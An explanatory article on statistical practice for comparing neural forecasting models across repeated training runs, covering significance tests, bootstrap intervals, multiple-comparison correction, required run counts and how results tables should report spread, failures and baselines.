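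With three runs of each model there are only 20 possible orderings. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so three runs can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Four runs of each can, since the smallest possible p-value is then 0.029. The test can also give too many or too few false positives when the two models have very different spreads. It ignores the size of a failure, so a run with an error of 90 counts the same as one with 59, which may not be what a user wants.

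A bootstrap interval for the difference in mean error uses the sizes of the errors without assuming they are normally distributed. The researcher resamples each model's runs with replacement and records the difference between the two means. After about 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling works badly with few runs because it treats the observed runs as if they were the whole distribution. For a single average of three runs, the resampling interval extends about 1.6 standard errors to each side, while an interval based on the t distribution extends 4.3. With 30 runs, they extend 1.9 and 2.0. Resampling also can't produce a failure that is absent from the observed runs. If one run in 30 fails, a sample of five runs has an 84% chance of containing no failures.

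### Resampling runs and test windows together

A two-level bootstrap accounts for both random variation between training runs and the choice of test period. The researcher first draws runs of each model with replacement, then draws blocks of consecutive test windows with replacement. Every run has to use the same blocks, because a month that is hard to forecast is hard for all of them. The researcher then computes the difference between the two models' average scores over the drawn runs and windows. Repeating this procedure thousands of times gives an interval for the difference.

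Knopov and Shvai point to a closely related method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT. It resamples training seeds and individual test examples together. A forecaster would replace the individual examples with blocks of windows.

The earlier formula for combining the two sources of uncertainty, extended to several runs of each model, is

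$$SE=\sqrt{SE_{\text{test}}^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Comparing the error from training runs with the error from the choice of test days shows whether more runs would help. For the three-layer RNN's gap of 0.81 points to the naive forecast, variation between runs contributes a standard error of only 0.06, while the Diebold–Mariano test on the RNN ensemble implies about 0.48 from the choice of test days. If that figure also applies to single networks, the combined standard error is still 0.48, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. A thousand more runs would barely reduce this uncertainty, but four times as many test days would roughly halve it.

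The two-level bootstrap has the weaknesses of both its parts. Its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs or few blocks, and it can't represent conditions missing from the test period, such as a financial crisis.

### Bouthillier's rule

With enough runs, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on $P(A>B)$, the probability that one run of A does better than one run of B. They recommend 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful difference, because it separated ordinary fluctuations from published improvements in all five of their tasks. For normal scores with equal spreads, this threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 run-to-run standard deviations.

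The researcher matches each run of A with a run of B, at random if there is no natural pairing, and counts the share of pairs that A wins. Bootstrapping the pairs gives a 95% interval for this share. If the lower end is 0.5 or less, the result is not significant. If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the difference is too small to be meaningful. Otherwise, the researcher follows Bouthillier and colleagues in concluding that A is better.

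They simulated this rule and a simpler one that requires a fixed improvement of about two standard deviations, the average size of published improvements:

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed improvement, one run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Fixed improvement, average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| $P(A>B)$ with a threshold of 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

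A can satisfy the rule even when its estimated share of wins is below 0.75, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed that threshold. For example, if A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 0.69 and the interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.85, so A satisfies the rule. With 29 independent runs of each model, comparing every run of A with every run of B uses 841 pairs and gives a more precise estimate than pairing the runs at random.

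Passing the threshold shows that the gap is large relative to the spread, not that it matters in practice. Two models that vary very little between runs can pass with a 0.1% difference in error, while a large average improvement can fail if one of the models varies widely.

### Why matching seed numbers doesn't create a pair

Pairing test windows removes the difficulty that both models share. Pairing runs by seed, such as comparing seed 1 of model A with seed 1 of model B, reduces the variance of the difference only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. They may not, because the same seed number gives two different architectures unrelated starting weights.

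Bouthillier and colleagues say that pairing initial weights across architectures wouldn't help much but wouldn't hurt. That is nearly true with 30 runs, but with five, pairing makes the interval about 20% wider for no benefit, because a paired t-test has four degrees of freedom instead of about eight. A paired test that only flips the signs of the differences has just 32 combinations of signs with five pairs, so its two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625.

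Pairing makes sense when two runs share something that affects both scores. In some experiments in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, the seed also determined the evaluation data, so runs with the same seed were evaluated on the same questions. Similarly, the scores of two adapters attached to the same trained forecasting model both depend on how well that model's training run turned out. Researchers can check whether pairing is worthwhile by calculating the correlation between the two models' scores across seeds.

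### Correcting for many comparisons

The stock-index study has 24 networks, which make 276 pairs. If all the networks were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 14 significant differences on average.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. For $m$ tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040. The first passes because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. The third also fails because testing has already stopped, although it would be significant on its own. The method doesn't require the tests to be independent, so it can be used for comparisons that share a model, which are related.

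Whether a difference is significant depends on which tests are corrected together. The p-value of 0.004 for the LSTMs with 30 and 10 units would not be significant after a correction over all 276 pairs. At least 23 pairs, the neighbours in the ranking, have larger p-values, so its limit would be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002. If the researchers had planned only to compare the 30-unit LSTM with the other five single-layer LSTMs, the difference would be significant. The other four gaps are much clearer, so this comparison would be tested last, with a limit of 0.05.

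Researchers should therefore choose the group of tests before seeing the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's correction separately within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests, and lists them so that readers can judge the grouping. To test only whether the best of many models beats a benchmark, forecasters can use tests designed for this, such as White's reality check and Hansen's later version, which *Forecasting* describes.

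### How many runs a comparison needs

The required number of runs follows from the gap, the spread and two error rates. A 5% significance level allows 5% false positives, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. With $n$ runs of each model, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}}$$

The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting $\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

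$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

For the LSTMs with 30 and 10 units, this is 7.85 × (0.56² + 0.51²) / 0.42², or about 26 runs of each. For the RNNs with 200 and 50 units, it is 7.85 × (2.73² + 0.83²) / 0.11², or about 5,280 runs of each. The two best networks in the study, the three-layer RNN and the 30-unit LSTM, would need about 400 runs each.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for tests of AI agents. If the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%.

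The formula slightly underestimates $n$ when $n is small, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviations. It also requires a known gap, but the 95% interval for the LSTM gap runs from 0.14 to 0.70, which changes the required number of runs from 230 to 10. It is better to base $n$ on the smallest gap that would matter to a user. If a gap of 0.11 index points wouldn't matter, there is no reason to train about 5,280 networks of each kind to detect it.

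Bouthillier and colleagues calculate the number for their own rule. With $\gamma$ for the threshold, $\alpha$ for the rate of false positives, $\beta$ for the rate of missed improvements and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal probability function $\Phi$, they use

$$n\ge\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)}{\sqrt{6}\,(\tfrac12-\gamma)}\right)^2$$

With both error rates at 5%, a threshold of $\gamma=0.75$ requires 29 runs, and thresholds below 0.55 require more than 700. Accepting a 20% chance of missing a real improvement reduces the 29 runs to 17.

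Rank tests need similar numbers of runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) simulated how often a Mann–Whitney test would detect that competing methods had worst-case results 1.5 times as large as those of its own method. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15.

### Showing that two models are about equal

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, since the test may have had too few runs. To claim equality, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, called the margin, and show that the true gap lies within it. The usual method requires the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap to fall inside the margin.

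Knopov and Shvai compare two ways of training an image classifier. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but each method had only two runs, which gave about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs of each method, even if the two were exactly equal.

For the RNNs with 200 and 50 units, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.77 to 0.99 index points. A researcher who had chosen a margin of one point could just call them equivalent on this test period, but with a margin of half a point the comparison would be undecided. The distinction between "equivalent" and "not significantly different" matters here because 30 runs are enough to show that the two models are equivalent to within one point, but far too few to rank them.

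### How poorly a few runs measure the spread

The formula for the number of runs needs standard deviations, which usually come from a small pilot experiment. For normal scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table shows this interval for different numbers of runs, along with the smallest gap that a t-test would detect with 80% power:

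| Runs of each model | True SD as a multiple of the sample SD | Smallest detectable gap, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.4 |

After three runs, the true standard deviation could be half the published figure or six times as large. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so its error is even larger. If two models are equally variable and the estimate from a three-run pilot is 26 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 7 to about 1,000. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance instead of the estimate. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the risk of planning too few runs.

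Occasional failures make these intervals too optimistic. If none of eight runs failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to 37%. With 30 runs and no failures, it extends to about 12%.

Three runs can still help rule out large effects. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. The paper acknowledges that this test cannot rule out smaller effects. The rule is slightly looser than the usual 0.05 threshold, since a gap of exactly two pooled standard deviations with three runs per model has a p-value of about 0.07.

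### Published advice on the number of runs

Recommendations range from a few runs to about 30. Ahmed and colleagues report that *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*, by Gundersen and colleagues, calls for at least 25. Krishnamachari treats 10 as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable, but recommends substantially more for extreme percentiles. Saidd considered three seeds enough for the financial benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues also cite work that treats the number of runs needed as an open question.

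Twenty-five runs are a reasonable general standard because they are enough to detect a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between two models and to give a usable estimate of the spread. They are slightly too few to distinguish the LSTMs with 30 and 10 units, far too few for the two RNNs, and more than necessary for models five standard deviations apart.

The audit by Lu and colleagues supports choosing the number of runs separately for each comparison. For the result that had looked significant with three training runs, they used 15 seeds to estimate how many are needed to establish the direction of the difference, and got eight by a conservative rule and five by a more exact one. Another comparison was still undecided with ten. The estimate of eight assumes similar uncertainty for ten seeds on which they had less information. These numbers come from particular language tasks, so they can't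 serve as a minimum for forecasting, but the method would work there too.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A researcher who keeps adding runs until the difference becomes significant will too often find a difference that isn't real. If there is no real difference, testing at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs gives about a 14% chance of at least one significant result. Even a second test raises the chance to about 9%.

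*Procedural Adversarial Learning* reports no significant difference in a test with five seeds and p-values below 0.002 against all four competing methods in a later test with 15. The later results remain significant after correcting for all eight comparisons, four in each round, because multiplying 0.002 by eight gives 0.016, which is still below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 in the second round would have been much less convincing.

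The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of runs before training starts. If the spread is unknown, a researcher can run a pilot, use it only to estimate the standard deviations, and then set the final number without looking at which model is ahead. Another option is to plan two tests and require a p-value below 0.025 in each. A researcher can also keep adding runs until the interval for the gap is narrower than a chosen width. This is much safer than stopping when the interval excludes zero, because the width doesn't directly depend on which model is ahead.

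The plan should also state how to handle failed runs, since excluding one after seeing the results can change which model ranks higher. A rule based on validation error, applied equally to both models, avoids having to decide after the results are known.

Lu and colleagues fixed their protocol on October 3, 2026, and logged 147 later changes. They acknowledge that some of the data already existed, including the three training runs behind the preliminary result, so the plan was only partly made in advance. One of their predictions was that fewer than 80% of 15 seeds would agree on the direction of a difference, but 13 (87%) did. With so few seeds, the true rate could still be 80%.

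## What a report of results should contain

A results table with one average per model leaves out most of what readers need to judge a ranking. These are the items to add:

| Item | What to write | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Complete trainings of each configuration | It shows how far to trust the mean and the spread |
| What varied | Seeds, data splits or hardware, and what stayed fixed | The spread covers only what varied |
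| Meaning of ± | Standard deviation, standard error or interval, and over what | The three can differ several-fold |
| Mean and median | Both, for every score | A gap between them often points to failed runs |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | One value per model and score | It shows how far a future run may land from the mean |
| Interval for each important difference | The gap between two models, with a 95% interval | It shows whether the runs settle the order |
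| Failed runs | How many, by what definition, and what happened to them | Dropping them can change the winner |
| Tuning budget | Trials and search ranges for every model, including baselines | A model can win because it had more tuning |
| Per-run scores | A file with each run's seed, validation score and test score | Readers can calculate any other summary |
| Naive forecast | Its score on the same test windows | It shows whether the networks are worth using |

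### Saying what varied

*Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) is a good example of how to report seeds. The paper compares methods for predicting quantities whose values are very unevenly represented in the data. It lists its ten seeds and states that each one controls the split between training and validation data, the initial weights, the data order, dropout and the data-loading processes. It also warns that some GPU operations may still differ between runs with the same seed, and gives the total number of runs as 630 (9 datasets × 7 methods × 10 seeds).

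A report should also define "run". *What If TSF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take scenarios into account, gives the mean and sample standard deviation over three runs. Each run repeats the forecasting with the same inputs and settings, without retraining, so the standard deviation does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

All runs should use the same test data. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of AI models that learn from their own output, had scored one seed on a full set of problems and two others on only 175 of them. The paper then compared all three on the same 175 to isolate the effect of the seed. With one training method, the first seed lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained, while the other two lost 1.53 and 1.33. Even on the same problems, training helped with the first seed and hurt with the other two. Because there were only three seeds, the paper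 reports their individual values instead of a pooled p-value.

NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, written for a language-processing conference, asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs used in tuning, the range searched for each setting, and the method and criterion used to choose the values. Krishnamachari wants researchers to tune the baselines by the same procedure as their own method. If a team runs 100 tuning trials for its own model and five for a rival, part of the difference in results may come from the extra tuning.

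### What the ± sign stands for

Suppose a researcher trains three models ten times each and tests them on the same year of hourly electricity load. These are the invented RMSEs, in megawatts and sorted from lowest to highest:

| Model | RMSE of each run |
|---|---|
| A | 48.3, 49.1, 49.3, 49.7, 49.9, 50.1, 50.4, 50.7, 51.0, 51.5 |
| B | 48.9, 49.3, 49.7, 50.0, 50.3, 50.5, 50.8, 51.1, 51.4, 52.0 |
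| C | 48.1, 48.4, 48.6, 48.8, 49.0, 49.2, 49.4, 49.5, 50.0, 69.0 |

Model A has a mean of 50.0, a standard deviation of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.30. With $t$ for the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom (2.26 for ten runs), the 95% intervals for the long-run mean and for one future run are

$$\text{mean: }\ \bar{x}\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{future run: }\ \bar{x}\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

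Model A's mean score is probably between 49.3 and 50.7, and another run would probably score between 47.7 and 52.3. More runs would shrink the first interval towards zero width, but the second would never get much narrower than about two standard deviations either side of the mean.

A paper could correctly print model A's result as 50.0 ± 0.95 (standard deviation), 50.0 ± 0.30 (standard error) or 50.0 ± 0.7 (95% interval for the mean). Without a label, a reader might take 0.30 for the standard deviation and expect nearly all runs to land between 49.4 and 50.6, when six of the ten fell outside that range. The opposite mistake, taking 0.95 for the standard error, makes real differences look like noise. If two models with this spread differed by 1.0 over ten runs each, the gap would be 2.3 times its standard error and statistically significant, but a reader who made this mistake would dismiss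 it.

One sentence in the caption can prevent both mistakes: "Mean over ten training seeds on a fixed test year; ± is the sample standard deviation over seeds." Because it includes the number of runs, readers can convert the standard deviation into a standard error.

### The same results in two tables

Many papers would publish only this:

| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| A | **50.0** |
| B | 50.4 |
| C | 51.0 |

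A reader would conclude that A is the best model and C the worst. In the complete version below, a run counts as failed if its validation error was more than 20% above the median for its model, a rule the researcher set before testing. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same hour of the previous week.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning trials | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
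| Runs (failed) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (1) | n/a |
| Mean RMSE | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Median RMSE | 50.0 | 50.4 | 49.1 | n/a |
| SD of RMSE over runs | 0.95 | 0.96 | 6.3 | n/a |
| SD of RMSE over 52 weekly windows | 14.2 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| Mean RMSE minus that of A (95% interval over runs) | n/a | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.3) | 1.0 (−3.6 to 5.6) | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.5) |
| Mean MAPE | 4.12% | 3.98% | 4.21% | 4.35% |
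| SD of MAPE over runs | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.51 | n/a |

The results don't establish A's lead over B, because the interval for the gap includes zero. C ranks last only because of one failed run. It has the lowest median error and beats A in 73 of the 100 possible pairings of their runs. C's other nine runs have an average error of 49.0, which is 1.0 lower than A's (95% interval 0.2 to 1.8), so someone who checks each network on validation data and retrains after a failure should choose C. Someone who can train only once and can't check the result has reason to avoid it, because the failed run was 33% worse than the naive forecast. The risk of such a failure is poorly known, since one failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

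All three models also look less impressive next to the baseline. Model A improves on the naive forecast by only 3.5%, which may not justify running a neural network.

Reporting C's result as 51.0 ± 6.3 would be correct but misleading. A reader who assumes a symmetric spread would expect about one run in six to score below 44.7, but the best run scored 48.1. For scores this lopsided, the median, the range and the number of failures are more useful than the mean and standard deviation.

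### Marking ties and rounding

Most tables print only the lowest error in bold. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every model within the significance bounds of the best one. By mean RMSE, that would put all three invented models in bold. B's interval is fairly narrow, so B can't be much worse than A on this test year, but C's is wide because one failed run makes its mean very uncertain. The table should therefore print the intervals next to the means so that readers can see this difference. With only two or three runs of each model, almost all the models would be bold for lack of evidence, even if they were not equally good.

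The interval has to be for the difference between two models. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. For example, the 95% interval for A's mean is 49.3 to 50.7, and the interval for the mean of C's nine successful runs is 48.5 to 49.5. These overlap slightly, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The forecasting leaderboard *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained, statistical and task-specific models on 100 tasks and publishes intervals only for pairs of models. The pretrained model Chronos-2 is clearly first, but two others, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, are too close for either to be a clear second. For point forecasts, their order depends on which summary measure is used. TiRex wins a larger share of its comparisons with other models (77.0% against 76.1%), while TimesFM-2.5 has a slightly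 larger average improvement over the seasonal naive forecast (30.2% against 30.0%). A table could give both the rank "2–3".

Extra decimals can suggest a ranking that the data don't support. With a standard error of 0.30, one decimal is enough for the mean, since another ten runs would probably change even that digit. A standard deviation from ten normally distributed scores is uncertain by about 24%, so 0.95 needs no more digits. The unrounded values belong in the file of per-run scores, where readers can use them to find copying errors like the duplicated rows in the Treasury yield tables.

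### When RMSE and MAPE disagree

In the complete table, A has the lower mean RMSE and B the lower mean MAPE. The gap in MAPE is 0.14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.21, so retraining is unlikely to reverse it. The gap in RMSE could easily be due to chance, so the two scores don't really conflict. Researchers should check whether each gap could be due to chance before trying to explain why the two metrics rank the models differently.

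If both gaps are clear but favour different models, the models make different kinds of errors. The report should then break the errors down, for example into the tenth of hours with the highest load and the tenth with the lowest. It should also name the main score, which the researchers should choose before testing, based on which errors harm the user most. Averaging a model's RMSE rank and MAPE rank avoids that choice, but the average doesn't measure what any user needs to know. Shchur and colleagues warn that combining conflicting scores within one task makes its objective ambiguous. The report should also state what error the training minimised, because a network trained on squared error is at a disadvantage when the score is MAPE.

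The RMSE and MAPE columns should also come from the same runs. If a paper reports the lowest RMSE from one run and the lowest MAPE from another, no single trained network achieved both results.

### Separate columns for windows and runs

The complete table has separate rows for the spread over runs and the spread over windows. A reader who mistook A's window spread (14.2) for its run-to-run spread (0.95) would estimate that a new run of A has only about a 55% chance of beating the naive forecast, instead of about 97%.

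Neither row alone shows whether A would beat the naive forecast in another year. That takes the differences between the two in each window. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 5 over the 52 weeks and the weeks are independent. The choice of weeks then adds a standard error of 5 / √52 = 0.69, and combining it with the 0.30 from training gives

$$\sqrt{0.69^2+0.30^2}\approx 0.76$$

The 95% interval for A's advantage over the naive forecast widens from 1.1–2.5 to about 0.3–3.3, and dependence between the weeks would usually widen it further. A table should state which of these two intervals it contains.

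### What conferences and leaderboards ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a checklist for authors since 2021. NeurIPS (2021) developed it with dozens of researchers and borrowed from an earlier reproducibility checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the 2022 version.

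In the checklist of its 2026 paper template, NeurIPS asks authors for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims. Authors should state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. The checklist sets no minimum number of runs. Authors should also report the computing time of each run and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more than the paper reports. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review, but authors may answer "No" to the question about error bars if they give a reason, such as the cost of computing, and this is generally not grounds for rejection.

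Checklists lead to more disclosure, though not necessarily more runs. *MSAR*, a forecasting paper from November 2026, states in its checklist that it has no error bars or significance tests, bases its improvements on point estimates, and didn't systematically measure variation across seeds. Readers at least learn that the spread is unknown. Coakley and Gundersen describe three to ten runs as typical in studies that do measure it.

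Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, thinks these rules have gone too far. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he says that the 2021 checklist had a single question about error bars, which he calls reasonable because it is worth knowing whether a result is stable. By 2024 it had a long paragraph on normal approximations and asymmetric bars. He asks "Who does this help?" and points out that nobody has shown that the rules improve papers, while the conference still doesn't require authors to release code. He is right that the formula for the error bar matters less than the runs themselves. Listing model C's ten scores shows the failure more clearly than any error bar. But his argument is weaker where the gaps between models are about as large as the spread between runs, as they often are in forecasting, because confusing a standard deviation with a standard error can then change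 which model a reader picks.

According to Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, ranking pretrained forecasting models by one aggregate score has become the standard way to compare them. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) similarly criticizes long-term forecasting research for measuring success by relative improvement in averaged errors on a fixed set of benchmarks.

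The *fev-bench* leaderboard publishes more than most, listing not only average scores but also each model's running time, how often it failed to produce a forecast, and the share of tasks whose data its developers had used in training. Its intervals come from resampling the 100 tasks 1,000 times, so they show whether a ranking would hold for a different choice of tasks, but they don't measure the effect of retraining. This omission hardly matters for the pretrained models at the top, whose weights are fixed, but it does matter for networks such as PatchTST and DeepAR, which need training for each task.

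When a model crashes or runs out of time, the leaderboard substitutes the score of the seasonal naive forecast. This allows all models to be compared on the same tasks, but it can give a failed model too good a score. If the researcher in the invented example did the same with C's failed run, C's mean would fall from 51.0 to 49.3, the lowest of the three. The count of failures, which the leaderboard also publishes, is therefore essential. The statistical ensemble, for example, failed on four of the 100 tasks.

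### Paying for the runs

The usual objection to repeated runs is the amount of compute they require. Running each of 12 models 25 times takes 300 training runs, and a team with a large network may have enough compute for only a few. Coakley and Gundersen had to limit the number of models and datasets in their study because they trained each one 100 times.

Not every model needs the same number of runs. A team could start with five runs of each of the 12 models, which is enough to detect gaps of about two standard deviations. If three models remain in contention, it could then train each of those 25 more times. That makes 135 runs in total, compared with 300 for training all 12 models 25 times. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because the finalists were partly lucky in the first round and including those scores would make them look better than they are. The table should give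 the number of runs in every row so that readers don't mistake a rough estimate for a precise one.

The first round should rank models by their medians. If a model like C fails in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one failure, and a single failure like C's would raise the mean by about four points. Ranking by the mean would often eliminate such a model even though it usually performs well. The team should still report the failures.

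Some networks are too expensive to train even five times. Their developers can repeat the training of a smaller version, or of the full model on one dataset, and report the spread as a rough guide. They should also mark every result that rests on a single run, as *MedForge-RSI* (2026) does in a study of systems that learn to detect faked medical images. The best score in that study was 87.0, but two more runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three was 79.3, no better than a version without any learning.

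Publishing the score of each run takes almost no extra work and lets several teams share the training. If two groups each publish five runs of the same configuration on the same test windows, a third can combine them into ten without training anything, provided that the software and data match. Saving each run's forecasts is better still, because later researchers can then compute scores that the original team didn't think of, or test whether an ensemble would help. Coakley and Gundersen put their training data and results online.

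### What one run can still show

In the invented example, a paper that ran each model once could have reported any of the six rankings. A's run at 48.3 beats nearly every run of the other two models, and C has both the lowest and the highest of the 30 scores. A single run of each model therefore can't establish a ranking when the models are close, or show how stable a model is or how often it fails.

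Large gaps can still be informative. If two models have the same run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, a gap between single runs is clear at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

The reader has to find $\sigma$ elsewhere, ideally in a study that trained the same model repeatedly on similar data. Published values for forecasting networks range from less than 0.1% of the mean error to about 6%, excluding those that probably had failed runs. The gap needed to tell two models apart could therefore be as small as 0.3% or as large as 17%. A 1% improvement from one run of an unfamiliar network is weak evidence. Halving the error is hard to attribute to luck, unless the rival's run failed.

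If a model is trained separately on many datasets and consistently beats its competitors, as ModernTCN does, lucky seeds are also an unlikely explanation. Differences in tuning could still explain the wins.

One run is enough for a deterministic method or for a pretrained model with published weights and deterministic forecasts. For a network the researchers trained themselves, a single score shows that the procedure reached that error at least once on that test period. If the paper doesn't say this was the only run, the score may be the best of several, and readers should expect a new run to do somewhat worse.
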